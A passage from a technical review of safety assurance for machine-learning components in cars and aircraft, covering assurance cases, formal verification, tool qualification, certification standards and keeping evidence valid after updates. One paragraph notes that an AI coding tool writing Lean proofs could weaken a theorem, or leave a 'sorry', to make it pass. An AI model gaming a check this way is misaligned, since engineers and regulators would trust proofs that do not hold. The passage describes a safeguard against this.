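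Borg and colleagues took the 93 percent figure from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked in simulation that it suited SMIRK. They did not derive it from an acceptable accident rate, so the argument links the safety claim to test results without showing why 93 percent is enough or how many pedestrians such a system would hit.

Next, the data requirements specify that the images must show pedestrians from every angle, 10 to 100 metres away, standing still or moving at up to 15 km/h. Borg and colleagues generated 616 scenarios for each of eight simulated people, 4,928 in all, and divided the people between the datasets. The detector was trained on images of two men and a woman. For the final verification, the testers used another woman, a construction worker and a child.

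This division makes the test more demanding than a random split of the images would, because the detector was not trained on any images of these three people. But the results for "children" come from a single simulated boy. Although the collection as a whole includes every type of pedestrian in the ODD, as required, the training images contain no children.

The development log records how the team trained the detector, a standard network called YOLOv5s with about 7.5 million parameters, and its choice of a confidence threshold of 0.448 for reporting a pedestrian. The team chose this value to keep false alarms to 0.1 percent of images. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms but more missed pedestrians. A second network rejects objects that look unlike the training data. SMIRK permanently ignores any object this network rejects, so wrongly rejecting an unusual-looking pedestrian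 once is enough to prevent braking.

Engineers from a company that had not worked on the model planned and led the tests. They measured its performance on the whole verification set and on eight parts of it, such as running pedestrians and children. A detection counted as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least half of the area they covered together. Borg and colleagues show an example in which this ratio was 0.4 for a box drawn around a real pedestrian, so the detection counted as a false alarm even though braking would have been right.

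For this reason they also planned tests of the complete system. They selected 38 scenarios from 2,754 possible combinations of conditions, so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. Of these, 25 had pedestrians and 13 had objects such as cones. They added a second version of each scenario with small random changes. Four of the pedestrian scenarios use a man from the training images, so those four are weaker evidence about unfamiliar people. With so few scenarios, even if the 25 had been random samples, success in all of them would only support a success rate of at least 89 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

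### Inserting formal results automatically

Someone has to place each result in the diagram and replace it when the system changes. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) automated most of this work for software modelled in RoboChart, a language of states and transitions. Their method covers a robot's decision logic but does not analyse neural networks.

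1. An engineer enters a requirement through a template in restricted English and links it to a claim in the assurance case.
2. A generator turns the requirement into a formal assertion.
3. Existing software translates the RoboChart model and passes it to a suitable tool: FDR for sequences of events, PRISM for probabilities, or the theorem prover Isabelle.
4. A program reads the tool's report, creates an evidence item with the method, the claim and the outcome, and puts it in place of the old one.

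The program records failures as well as successes. This improves on the printed wrapper for valet parking, which added its claim regardless of the test result.

Yan and colleagues tried the method on a mail-delivery robot, a painting robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that unscrews laptop screens, with twelve assertions in total. Where experts had already written assertions by hand, the generated ones gave the same verdicts. Generation and insertion took less than 0.7 seconds for each robot. Filling in a template took an engineer 5 to 10 minutes per requirement, and saved 3 to 10 minutes of writing an assertion and 1 or 2 minutes of updating the case. By these estimates, the first run saves little or no time. The method is more useful when the model changes, because the engineer can repeat the checks without rewriting anything, or when nobody on the team could have written the assertions.

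An engineer still has to judge whether the assertion means what the English suggests. One requirement for a gas-detecting robot reads, in essence, "When the gas alarm occurs, the flag shall also be seen." The generated check tests whether the software can produce a sequence of events that the requirement forbids. A robot that detects gas and then freezes produces no such sequence, so it passes. The engineer also needs to check that the software cannot freeze, and the method has separate templates for that.

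The engineer also has to judge whether the verified requirements together establish the claim they support. For the mail robot, three battery requirements support the claim that it delivers the mail. For each of the eight offices without a charger, the probability of running out of power there must be below 0.5. The robot must make more than eight moves on average before it runs out of power. And there must be at least one possible sequence of events in which it does not get stuck.

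PRISM examined a model with 643,972 states and confirmed the first requirement for all eight offices. But a robot with a 12.5 percent chance of running flat at each office still meets that requirement, even though it is certain to run flat at one of them. It could also meet the other two requirements. The diagram shows formal evidence for all three goals beneath the claim, but meeting those goals does not establish the claim.

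### Language models as reviewers

Checking such inferences takes time. A safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could help. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash four published cases of 24 to 76 elements each, on lane keeping, trajectory prediction in a self-driving car, a pump for pain medication and a messaging server.

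Each model reviewed each case against four criteria from the GSN standard. Can a reader follow the argument? Is the notation correct? Is everything clear and complete? And do the premises justify the conclusion, or are there objections that defeat it? The researchers used three kinds of prompt: a plain instruction, one with detailed steps, and one with both steps and a worked example. With five runs of each combination, they obtained

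4 models × 4 cases × 4 criteria × 3 prompts × 5 runs = 960 reviews

Two assessors used a sample to agree on guidelines, and one of them then rated every review for informativeness, coherence (freedom from invented facts) and usefulness. All three scales run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The last two columns of the table cover only the fourth criterion, with the most detailed prompt.

| Model | Overall, plain prompt | Overall, steps and example | Informativeness of objections | Usefulness of objections |
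|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 1.95 | 1.10 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 1.20 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.49 | 1.30 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.53 | 1.20 | 3.55 |

Detailed prompts helped every model. The models' objections were very detailed but only moderately useful to the people who would have to act on them. A review that describes a problem at length, explains it and proposes a fix looks thorough even if the problem does not matter.

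In the pump's case, the label G3 appears twice, once for a goal about overdoses that had no support and once for a goal about underdoses that had plenty. DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged the overdose goal as lacking evidence, while Gemini wrongly flagged both. All four models sometimes missed unsupported goals, which a simple program could find without error by looking for branches that do not end in evidence.

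The models also scored the cases themselves, from 1 for perfect to 5 for totally flawed. Their average scores all lay between 2.5 and 3.75, but their individual scores agreed little. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was negative in nine of twelve comparisons. A developer who asked a different model could therefore easily have received a different score for the same case.

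These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so the scores are a poor guide to what a language model could do now. The study's design has a more lasting weakness, which is that Yu and colleagues had no list of the real faults in the four cases and so could not calculate what share of them any model found. They also did not give human reviewers the same task. A stronger experiment would insert known faults, such as the mail robot's missing total, into sound cases and count how many of them people and models find and how many false alarms they raise.

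### Objections to assurance cases

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 concluded that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, and had treated the case as paperwork.

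One remedy is to make authors record objections, known as defeaters, in the case itself. A rebutting defeater is evidence against a claim, such as a test in which the detector misses running pedestrians. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the link between the evidence and the claim, such as that three simulated people are too few to represent everyone. GSN now has symbols for such challenges and for marking an element as defeated. A regulator can learn more from an open defeater than from an argument that shows no objections, but the authors still have to think of the defeater, and people who are sure of their system may think only of objections they can answer.

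Independent reviewers can find gaps that developers missed. When people from SMIRK's partner organisations formally inspected its requirements, they found that two were missing, namely that the detector must recognise pedestrians regardless of size and regardless of appearance. These inspectors belonged to the same project, so complete outsiders might have found more. But appointing an independent reviewer does not guarantee a thorough review. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser who, Haddon-Cave found, supported its acceptance without having read the reports behind it.

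Another objection is that a neat diagram can make a weak inference look sound. In an example from the AMLAS guidance, a vehicle must identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. Hawkins and colleagues translate this into a requirement that every box the model produces be at most 10 percent larger than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. A detector that produces no boxes would satisfy this requirement. The developer therefore also needs a requirement on missed pedestrians, but a diagram without one would still look complete.

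Defenders of GSN can reply that the same gap would be harder to find in fifty pages of prose, and that the notation shows reviewers where to ask for a justification. This is a fair reply if reviewers do ask. According to Yu and colleagues, reviewers of a very large case may spend so much effort reconstructing the argument that they comment mainly on its presentation. Software could check labels and find missing branches, which would leave reviewers more time to examine the inferences.

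The third objection is to calculating numerical confidence in a whole argument. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined the proposed methods in 2017 and showed that they can give implausible results. They also found that proponents usually relied on illustrative examples instead of controlled experiments or historical studies. The language models' scores illustrate the related problem that four reviewers can use the same scale, produce similar averages and still disagree about nearly every case.

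Supporters of such scores answer that a rough number can direct attention to the weakest branch, as the separate values for disbelief and uncertainty in the previous section do. For that purpose, the scores only need to rank the doubts correctly. Using them to decide whether a vehicle may carry passengers would require evidence that systems whose arguments scored higher have been safer. Until such evidence exists, it is more defensible for a developer to report measured failure rates with their confidence levels and describe the unresolved objections in words.

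## Bringing new tools into existing engineering and certification processes

Before regulators weigh an assurance case, they usually want to see that the developer followed its industry's standards. These standards list the activities engineers must carry out and the records they must keep, and most date from when people wrote all software by hand. A team that uses Marabou to prove something about a neural network must therefore show which of the required activities the proof completes and give reasons to trust Marabou.

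### Tracing code to requirements

DO-178C, the international standard for aircraft software, grades software from level A, where a failure could cause a crash, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. At the stricter levels, the standard requires developers to link each piece of code to a requirement and to measure how much of the code the tests execute. Cofer considers both practices unworkable for neural networks. In conventional software, code that no test reaches is a warning sign because it may do something the requirements don't call for.

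Engineers get no such warning from a neural network. The program that runs the network mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, and it does so for every input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore reach 100 percent coverage.

Engineers can still trace a network's requirements to those of the aircraft. According to Agogino and colleagues, they lose this traceability one step lower, where examples in a dataset replace detailed requirements, and the loss is clearest for perception. Agogino and colleagues add that measures such as the share of wrong classifications do not readily relate to safety objectives. SMIRK's developers had this difficulty with their 93 percent figure.

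### From the V to the W

Engineers usually draw the development process as a V. Going down the left side, they break the requirements for the aircraft into requirements for its systems, and then for individual items of software and hardware. They build these items at the bottom of the V. Going up the right side, they test each level against the requirements at the same level on the left.

The draft aviation standard for machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, puts a V for learning in front of the V for implementation, which makes a W. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the work runs roughly as follows:

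1. Engineers assign requirements to a "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs.
2. They set quality criteria for the data, collect it, and divide it into sets for training, tuning and testing.
3. They design and train the model.
4. They check the data and the trained model against the requirements, which completes the first V.
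5. They turn the model into software or hardware under the existing standards, DO-178C and its hardware counterpart DO-254.
6. They integrate the result and test it in the larger system.

Engineers can now assign a new tool to a specific step. FRET belongs in the first step, Marabou in the fourth, and a test bench with the aircraft's own computer in the last.

Engineers need to take particular care where the two Vs meet, because converting a network for the aircraft's computer can change its behaviour even if every line of the new code is correct. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers cannot verify that the converted network matches the trained one by examining the software or hardware items separately. They have to compare the two networks after integration.

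The W-model suits a product whose training ends before it enters service, but developers of self-driving cars tend to work iteratively. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) compares three of these developers' processes with the classical V-model.

- **VVM**, a German research project, keeps the V but organises it around driving scenarios. Engineers derive the scenarios from the ODD, use them for both design and testing, and then assess the remaining risk.
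- **Waymo** goes through two Vs in each round, one for the process by which it judges safety and one for the vehicle. It treats its safety figures as predictions until deployment, and afterwards compares them with what happened on the road.
- **Tesla** runs new networks silently in customers' cars. More than 200 triggers pick out moments when a network's predictions look wrong. The recordings become labelled training data and new tests, and the company retrains the network.

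Ullrich and colleagues combine these ideas in an "iterative data-based V-model", which repeats the V and formalises the use of real and simulated data. They deliberately leave the safety argument to the developer and only sketch how the model applies to automated driving. Engineers can use the model to decide where an activity belongs, but not how much of it is enough. This gap is largest in Tesla's process, where Ullrich and colleagues found no published safety argument for the step from silent running to controlling the car, the step a regulator would most want to examine.

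### How much trust a tool needs

Tool qualification means showing that engineers can trust a tool's output for its intended use. In aviation, they can skip qualification if they verify the output as thoroughly as they would have without the tool. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) applies a similar principle to AI-based tools. A tool may not need qualification if someone independently verifies all its output. If engineers rely on unverified output in safety-related work, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

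DO-178C has five tool qualification levels (TQLs), and TQL-1 is the strictest. A tool's level depends on the harm a fault in it could do and on the level of the aircraft software.

| What the tool could do | Software level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, where engineers also use its result to justify skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
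| Miss an error, with no other work skipped | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-5, the team writes down what it needs the tool to do, tests that the installed version does it, and controls changes to that version. The team doesn't need the tool's source code. The stricter levels also require evidence about how the tool's developers specified and built the tool, and at TQL-1 the effort is close to that for level A software.

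Marabou adds nothing to the aircraft's software, so it cannot insert an error, but it can miss one by reporting no violation when one exists. If the team treats the proof as one more check, TQL-5 is enough. If the team uses the proof as a reason to drop other tests, a level A or B component would require TQL-4. The draft standard currently covers learned components only at levels C and D, where Marabou would need TQL-5 either way.

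Training software is a harder case because the weights it produces go into the aircraft. Under the same table, it would need TQL-3 at level C, a demanding standard for a large open-source library that changes every few weeks. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA requires developers to qualify the training environment only if they claim credit for it. EASA would prefer that developers rely on that environment as little as possible and concentrate on the finished model.

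Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, engineers first ask whether a malfunction of a tool could introduce an error or leave one undetected. If so, they estimate how likely they are to prevent or notice the malfunction. High confidence puts the tool at tool confidence level 1, which requires no qualification, while medium confidence puts it at level 2 and low confidence at level 3. At levels 2 and 3, the team can qualify the tool by pointing to its record in earlier projects, assessing how its developers worked, testing it, or showing that its developers followed a safety standard. For the most dangerous functions, ISO 26262 favours testing and development to a safety standard.

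For a car developer using Marabou, level 3 is more realistic than level 1 unless the team has some check on the results besides simulation and road tests. The claim that those tests would expose anything Marabou missed is a weak argument for level 1, because teams usually run a verifier to find rare violations that tests are unlikely to catch.

Neither standard contains specific tests for a neural-network verifier. A sensible set would include networks in which engineers have planted violations, some at the very edge of the permitted inputs. Other tests would confirm that the verifier rejects types of network it does not support and reports problems too large to finish as undecided. If the verifier finds all of 300 planted violations, the team can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of violations of that kind. Because real violations may be of another kind, DO-333,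 the aviation supplement on formal methods, also requires a justification that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false.

### Checking the result instead of the tool

Engineers can avoid much of this work by checking each result. When Marabou finds a violation, it returns the input that causes it, and anyone can confirm the violation by running the network on that input. A report that no violation exists is harder to check, but a verifier can support it with a certificate.

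Take a "network" with a single neuron, y = max(0, x − 1), where x lies between 0 and 3. The claim is that y always stays below 2.1. To prove it, the verifier assumes the opposite, y ≥ 2.1, and looks for a contradiction in each of the neuron's two cases. If x ≤ 1, then y = 0, which contradicts the assumption at once. If x ≥ 1, then y = x − 1, and three inequalities hold:

y − x ≤ −1, x ≤ 3, −y ≤ −2.1

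Adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.1, which is impossible. The certificate lists the cases and, for each one, the inequalities to add and the numbers to multiply them by. The checker does the arithmetic and confirms that the cases cover every possibility. Because it does not search, it can be a much smaller program than the verifier. It will reject a false claim even if a bug in the verifier produced it. Marabou can produce such certificates. For a network with many neurons, however, the number of cases can become enormous, and so can the certificate.

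Proof checkers are especially valuable when nobody would trust the proof's author, as with an AI system. Vin and colleagues used Claude Code, an AI coding tool from Anthropic, to write the Lean proofs for ScenicProver's drone study in only a few minutes. They had written the proofs for the emergency-braking study by hand, which took significant time, although they consider the two studies similarly complex. This was not a controlled comparison, and their experience with the first set of proofs may have helped them know what to ask for. Still, the difference is large enough to make proofs practical for more projects.

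ScenicProver, not Claude Code, generates each theorem from a contract, and Lean then accepts or rejects the proof. This separation matters because an AI tool that could edit the theorem might weaken it to make it easier to prove. A team also has to reject proofs that introduce new axioms or contain "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a missing step, because Lean gives only a warning about "sorry".

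Lean can accept a proof that a component meets its contract even when the contract is wrong. In the braking study, the safety filter must order full braking when the estimated distance falls to a set buffer plus the largest estimation error. If an engineer writes the contract with the error subtracted instead of added, and the error can reach 0.1 metres, the car may get 0.2 metres too close before it brakes. Lean will still accept a proof that the filter meets this contract. ScenicProver might expose the mistake at the next level up, where another proof must show that the component contracts together keep the car at a safe distance. The top-level contract has no such check. The drone's contract covers only the wall and the ground, so a drone that flies into a tree can still satisfy it.

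The assumptions can also be wrong. A data sheet may be false, or two assumptions may contradict each other, in which case Lean will accept a proof of any claim, even a false one, that depends on both. ScenicProver also has to translate each component into Lean before anyone can prove something about it, and a translation error would yield a valid proof about a program that the drone does not run. When proofs take minutes instead of weeks, engineers would do well to spend the time they save on reviewing contracts.

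### Matching tools to evidence needs

The 2024 NASA report by Agogino and colleagues sets out the kinds of evidence that learned components need. It covers static networks trained on labelled data before deployment. Its appendices describe tools that can supply some of this evidence, including FRET, SYSAI and SafeDNN.

SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI) fits a statistical model to the results of many runs and uses it to choose the next runs, so that they concentrate where the system changes from safe to unsafe. A map of the starting positions and headings from which an aircraft taxies safely is a typical product. SafeDNN is a NASA project that develops methods for analysing trained networks. One of them looks for patterns of neuron activity that always accompany a certain output, and turns them into rules of the form

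∀x: σ(x) ⇒ N(x) = c

where σ(x) means that input x produces the pattern, and c is the network's answer. A verifier can then check the rule for every input. This partly makes up for the lack of a written specification, but only partly, because the rule describes what the network does. An expert still has to decide whether the network ought to do it.

| Evidence needed | What it has to show | Tools |
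|---|---|---|
| Requirements | They are complete, consistent and unambiguous | FRET |
| Data | The training and test data represent the ODD | SYSAI |
| Choice of model | The chosen design suits the task | SYSAI, which can compare network designs |
| Trained model | It performs well on new inputs and tolerates small disturbances | SYSAI, SafeDNN |
| Converted model | It performs as well as the trained one | Repeated tests on the same data |
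| Operation | The system respects stated limits in use | Monitors built with Copilot or R2U2 |

The requirement to perform well on new inputs has a precise form. The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's error in real use and its error on the training data. Nobody can measure the first figure in advance, so engineers substitute the error on test data that they kept out of training. If they test a finished network on n independent examples and measure an error rate e, then with confidence 1 − δ its true error rate is at most

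e + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

In its guidance, EASA asks for a numerical bound on generalisation. One of the simplest bounds puts the true error rate at no more than about 4.9 percent, with 99.9 percent confidence, when the measured error on 10,000 test images is 3 percent. The bound holds only if the test images come from the same distribution as the images in service. If dirt builds up on the camera over a season, this condition is not met, however many images the team tested.

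In their NASA report, Agogino and colleagues state that they did not consider what evidence would be sufficient for a component of a given criticality, or how to determine that criticality. They leave sufficiency to a later revision. A developer can use the report to find missing kinds of evidence, but cannot cite it to show that a bound of 4.9 percent is acceptable.

### The European and American routes

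A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on the missing aviation standard, ED-324, since 2019. In August 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft, and SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, however, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December. The supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027, so the first developers to apply the standard will probably have to work without them. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee has not agreed on guidance for level A or B software, and the first edition leaves both out.

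Europe is writing general rules before it approves products. EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020 and has since issued guidance for systems that assist people or work with them. At first it will accept only components trained offline on labelled data, at level C or below. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA's September 2026 account of its work lists guidance, research and proposed rules, and no approved products.

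EASA proposed its first detailed rules in November 2025, which it intends to carry the requirements of the EU's AI Act into aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026, that EASA had not answered them by September, and that a second proposal will adapt the rules to individual fields of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance on advanced automation and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The Boeing collision-avoidance network was trained this way, so EASA's initial limits would have excluded it regardless of what Marabou proved about it.

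In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual applications. A developer proposes a product, then agrees with the FAA in an "issue paper" on the evidence that would satisfy the existing rules. The main example is a function from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins submitted test results and descriptions of the network, its ODD, the data and the training. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can meet the requirements.

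This is a precedent, but Collins chose an easy case. The function is level D, where DO-178C does not require engineers to measure code coverage, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The small network also replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. Engineers can run that algorithm on the ground to get a correct answer for any input, which nobody can do for a pedestrian detector.

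The two authorities also object to the draft standard for different reasons. EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late for its rulemaking, while the FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers work instead of on the finished system. The FAA wants measurements of the deployed network, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. The FAA has a good point, since a team can follow every step of the W and still train a bad network. But measurements cover only the inputs that somebody thought to sample, and records of how the team chose its data can reveal what is missing.

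Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that without a common process, developers would have to certify the same component twice, and that the cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft. They work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, which would have to pay that cost. They recommend joint pilot projects and mutual recognition under the existing US–EU safety agreement. Certifying systems case by case does not remove the need for a standard. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

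### VALU3S and the measurement of improvement

Even a tool that regulators accept has to be worth its cost. VALU3S, a European project with 41 partners in ten countries, aimed to reduce the time and money that companies spend on verifying and validating automated systems. The partners classified existing methods and tools in a common framework, improved some of them, and built them into new workflows. They tried these in 13 use cases, including a remotely driven car, an aircraft engine controller, a farm robot, and a robot that disassembles products alongside workers with disabilities.

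Kanak (2023), in *Evaluation report including the evaluation of the improved V&V processes*, describes how the project measured its success. The partners defined 28 criteria, some for the checking process and others for the safety, cybersecurity and privacy of the system under test. Where possible, they measured each criterion for the old workflow and again for the new one at the end of the project. They also collected opinions with a method based on the Technology Acceptance Model, in which people's willingness to use a tool depends on how useful and easy to use they find it.

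Separating the two groups of criteria was a good decision. If a new workflow cuts testing from 40 hours to 30, it scores a 25 percent improvement in time, even if it saves those hours by running fewer tests and misses more faults, which only the second group could reveal. The partners did not have before-and-after figures for every criterion, and one use case dropped out when the company behind it left the project. The 13 use cases also differ too much for an average to mean much.

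Adding more criteria would not fix two weaknesses in the comparison. First, engineers who check the same system a second time already know where its faults are likely to be, so some of the time they save may come from experience rather than the tool. Second, the partners evaluated workflows they had helped to build, and the report's reviewers came from partner organisations. A company deciding whether to adopt one of these tools would learn more from a trial in which two teams check the same unfamiliar system, one with the old workflow and one with the new. An outsider would plant faults in the system beforehand and count how many each team finds.

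## Keeping evidence valid when the system or its surroundings change

Test reports and proofs describe the vehicle that engineers examined, and developers rarely leave a vehicle alone for long. They retrain the detector, fit a new camera or extend the ODD to another city. The old reports stay in the assurance case and look as convincing as before. For the car that has to stop ten feet from a pedestrian, four ordinary changes would have these effects:

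| Change | Evidence it can undo | Evidence that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | All proofs and tests of the old network, and tests of the whole car | Proof about the planner, braking tests |
| New camera | Detector tests, because the images look different | Proof about the planner, if the distance error stays within its limit |
| ODD extended to night driving | Detector tests, estimates of how often each scene occurs | Braking tests on the same road surfaces |
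| Required distance raised to 15 feet | Proof about the planner | Detector tests, if they cover the extra distance |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists further changes, such as new payloads, firmware, cloud services and users. It also warns that a claim about a deployed system can become invalid without an obvious failure.

### Small changes to a network

The one-neuron network from the previous section, y = max(0, x − 1), stays below 2.1 for every x between 0 and 3. Suppose retraining changes the weight on x from 1 to 1.04. At x = 3 the output is now

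1.04 × 3 − 1 = 2.12

so a 4 percent change in one weight has made a proved claim false. In a real network, retraining usually changes weights in many layers at once. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, contrast this with ordinary programming, where an edit often affects only a small part of the code and most of an old proof still applies. Verifiers that give exact answers therefore had to start again after every update.

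Their tool, IVAN, reuses the structure of the old proof. A verifier of this type first tries to prove the property for all inputs together. If its estimate is too rough, it picks a neuron, splits the problem into cases where that neuron's input is positive or negative, and continues until it has settled every case. IVAN starts from the old list of cases and drops the splits that did not help. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as starting afresh on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on aircraft collision-avoidance networks. It still checks every case against the new weights, so the old proof saves time but is not evidence for the new network.

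Reuse can also fail to save time. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied a related shortcut that reuses parts of a proof for many similar questions about a network. Its benefit varied widely with the network and the training method, and it sometimes slowed the verifier down. A version that decides when to use the shortcut was only 1.13 times as fast on average as the existing version.

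Developers can instead work out in advance which weights are safe. In the one-neuron example, the claim holds for any weight up to about 1.03, so the developer could let retraining choose any weight up to that limit and reduce a proposed 1.04 to 1.03. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) computes such regions for larger networks, including image classifiers and a hate-speech filter. Any update inside the region keeps the required performance on the old task, whatever data or training method produced it. The guarantee does not cover performance on the new task, and it assumes that the old task's data still represent the world.

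An updated model can score better on average and still make errors the old one did not. Suppose an old detector finds 9,300 of 10,000 pedestrians and a new one finds 9,500. The new one may have found 500 people the old one missed, but missed 300 the old one found. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these new misses negative flips. The negative flip rate here is 3 percent, and all 300 people could be wheelchair users.

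*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) measures how far the effects of language model updates spread beyond the intended inputs. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update should affect. Afterwards, anyone can compare the old and new models' answers on all other inputs, without needing to know the correct answers. With common fine-tuning methods, only about 7 to 36 percent of the changed decisions were on the declared inputs. One medical update raised accuracy on the other inputs by 1.1 points but changed 9.9 percent of the decisions on them.

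Training the new model to reproduce the old one's decisions on unlabelled examples reduced the spread enough to certify that at most 5 percent of outside decisions had changed. After retraining a detector for night driving, a carmaker could make the same comparison by running both versions on recorded daytime drives. But 5 percent would be a loose limit for a detector that is allowed to miss at most 7 percent of pedestrians.

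### Finding the claims that a change affects

Change-impact analysis identifies the evidence that engineers have to renew. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, propose attaching a list of inputs, with version numbers, to each item of evidence. If a is an input and v its current version, an item is out of date when its list contains a with an older version:

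∃i: a = aᵢ ∧ v > vᵢ

In one example, engineers simplify a fuel gauge's software architecture, and the new version number marks an analysis of the old architecture as suspect.

The Evidential Tool Bus (ETB) automates the next step, rerunning the affected work. Sorokin and colleagues describe what happens in the valet parking case when somebody changes the requirements file, Reqs:

1. ETB marks the goals that use Reqs directly. These are G6, which validates the requirements, G7, which translates them into formal specifications, and the goals above them, G2 and G1.
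2. It always reruns these goals. G7 produces a new specification file, Specs.
3. If Specs has not changed, for example because somebody only corrected a spelling mistake, the procedure can stop there.
4. If Specs has changed, ETB also reruns the goals that depend on it, including those for perception, planning and steering.

The savings depend on how finely the rules divide their inputs. In the published rules, every goal that does not use Reqs uses Specs, so a real change to a single requirement affects the whole case. If each component had a separate specification file, a change to the steering requirements would not affect the perception evidence. Sorokin and colleagues' list of affected goals omits scenario-based testing and the two monitoring goals, although these also use Specs. The list may just match a partial diagram, but a tool that followed it would keep old test results for a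 new requirement.

### Dependencies that nobody recorded

A more serious gap is that ETB could keep simulation results from an old detector after the team retrains the parking system's detector on new data. The training data file, Datasets, appears in the rules for perception, for the components together and for the top goal, but the rule for testing the whole car in simulation takes only the system, the specifications and the ODD. The system is only a text string giving the location of its files. If the team saves the new detector in the old location, none of the simulation test's recorded inputs change, so under these rules ETB would renew the perception claim but not rerun the simulation test.

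Indirect dependencies are especially easy to miss. In an example from Jaradat and colleagues, a life test supports a failure analysis, which supports a fault tree. Engineers can trace the effect of a new life test on the fault tree only if somebody has recorded both links.

In *Assay*, Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026) measured how many rechecks are missed when dependencies are ignored, using five ordinary software projects. Their tool ties each claim, such as "the tests pass", to a hash computed from the relevant code and everything it depends on. When they simulated edits to four random modules, a simpler method that looked only at each module's own code missed an average of 23 to 68 percent of the necessary rechecks, depending on the project. Including the dependencies meant rechecking between 8 and 82 percent of all claims. But the tool finds dependencies by reading the code, so it can overlook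 those that a program loads only while running. If it overlooks one, the claim will still look current after that dependency changes.

A learned detector has many dependencies outside its code, such as the labelling instructions, the simulator version and the library that resizes camera images. Existing methods for assurance cases also rely on recorded links, and according to *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025), one of them needs people to remove false alarms by hand. Teams can look for missing links by rerunning a random sample of the checks that the analysis did not flag for rerunning. If 59 reruns all give the same results as before, the team can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the unflagged checks would now give a different result.

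### An argument that regenerates itself

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes one framework for evidence from design, operation and later updates. Its example is a wheeled robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. A safety controller slows the robot when radiation reaches a warning level and stops it at a critical level.

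The design evidence comes from two models. FDR checked the first, written in RoboChart, and confirmed that the controller cannot get stuck. The second, written in PRISM, adds probabilities. On each move, the robot has a 1 percent chance of entering a forbidden zone and, if it does not, a 2 percent chance of encountering critical radiation.

When an engineer saves the file of properties to check, a plugin called PRISM2GSN runs PRISM, reads the results and rebuilds the argument in Goal Structuring Notation. The argument has a top goal and one subgoal per property, each linked to its formula and result. Engineers still link the RoboChart results by hand.

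The plugin, as described, monitors only the property file. If somebody raises the probability of critical radiation in the model to 5 percent, the argument will show the old results until an engineer saves the properties again. A regenerated argument may also be unconvincing. Eleven of the 17 published properties have PRISM calculate a number, such as the probability that the mission succeeds, without setting an acceptable value. If that probability fell by half, the plugin could insert the new figure under the same goal, and an engineer would have to decide whether the goal still held.

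One of the other six does not match its English description, which is that critical radiation always triggers an emergency stop. The formula is

P≥1[F(rad = 2 ∧ sw = 2)]

where rad = 2 means critical radiation and sw = 2 means emergency mode. This requires every mission to encounter critical radiation at some point, which happens in at most 8 percent of missions in the model. A formula closer to the description would be

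P≥1[G(rad = 2 ⇒ F sw = 2)]

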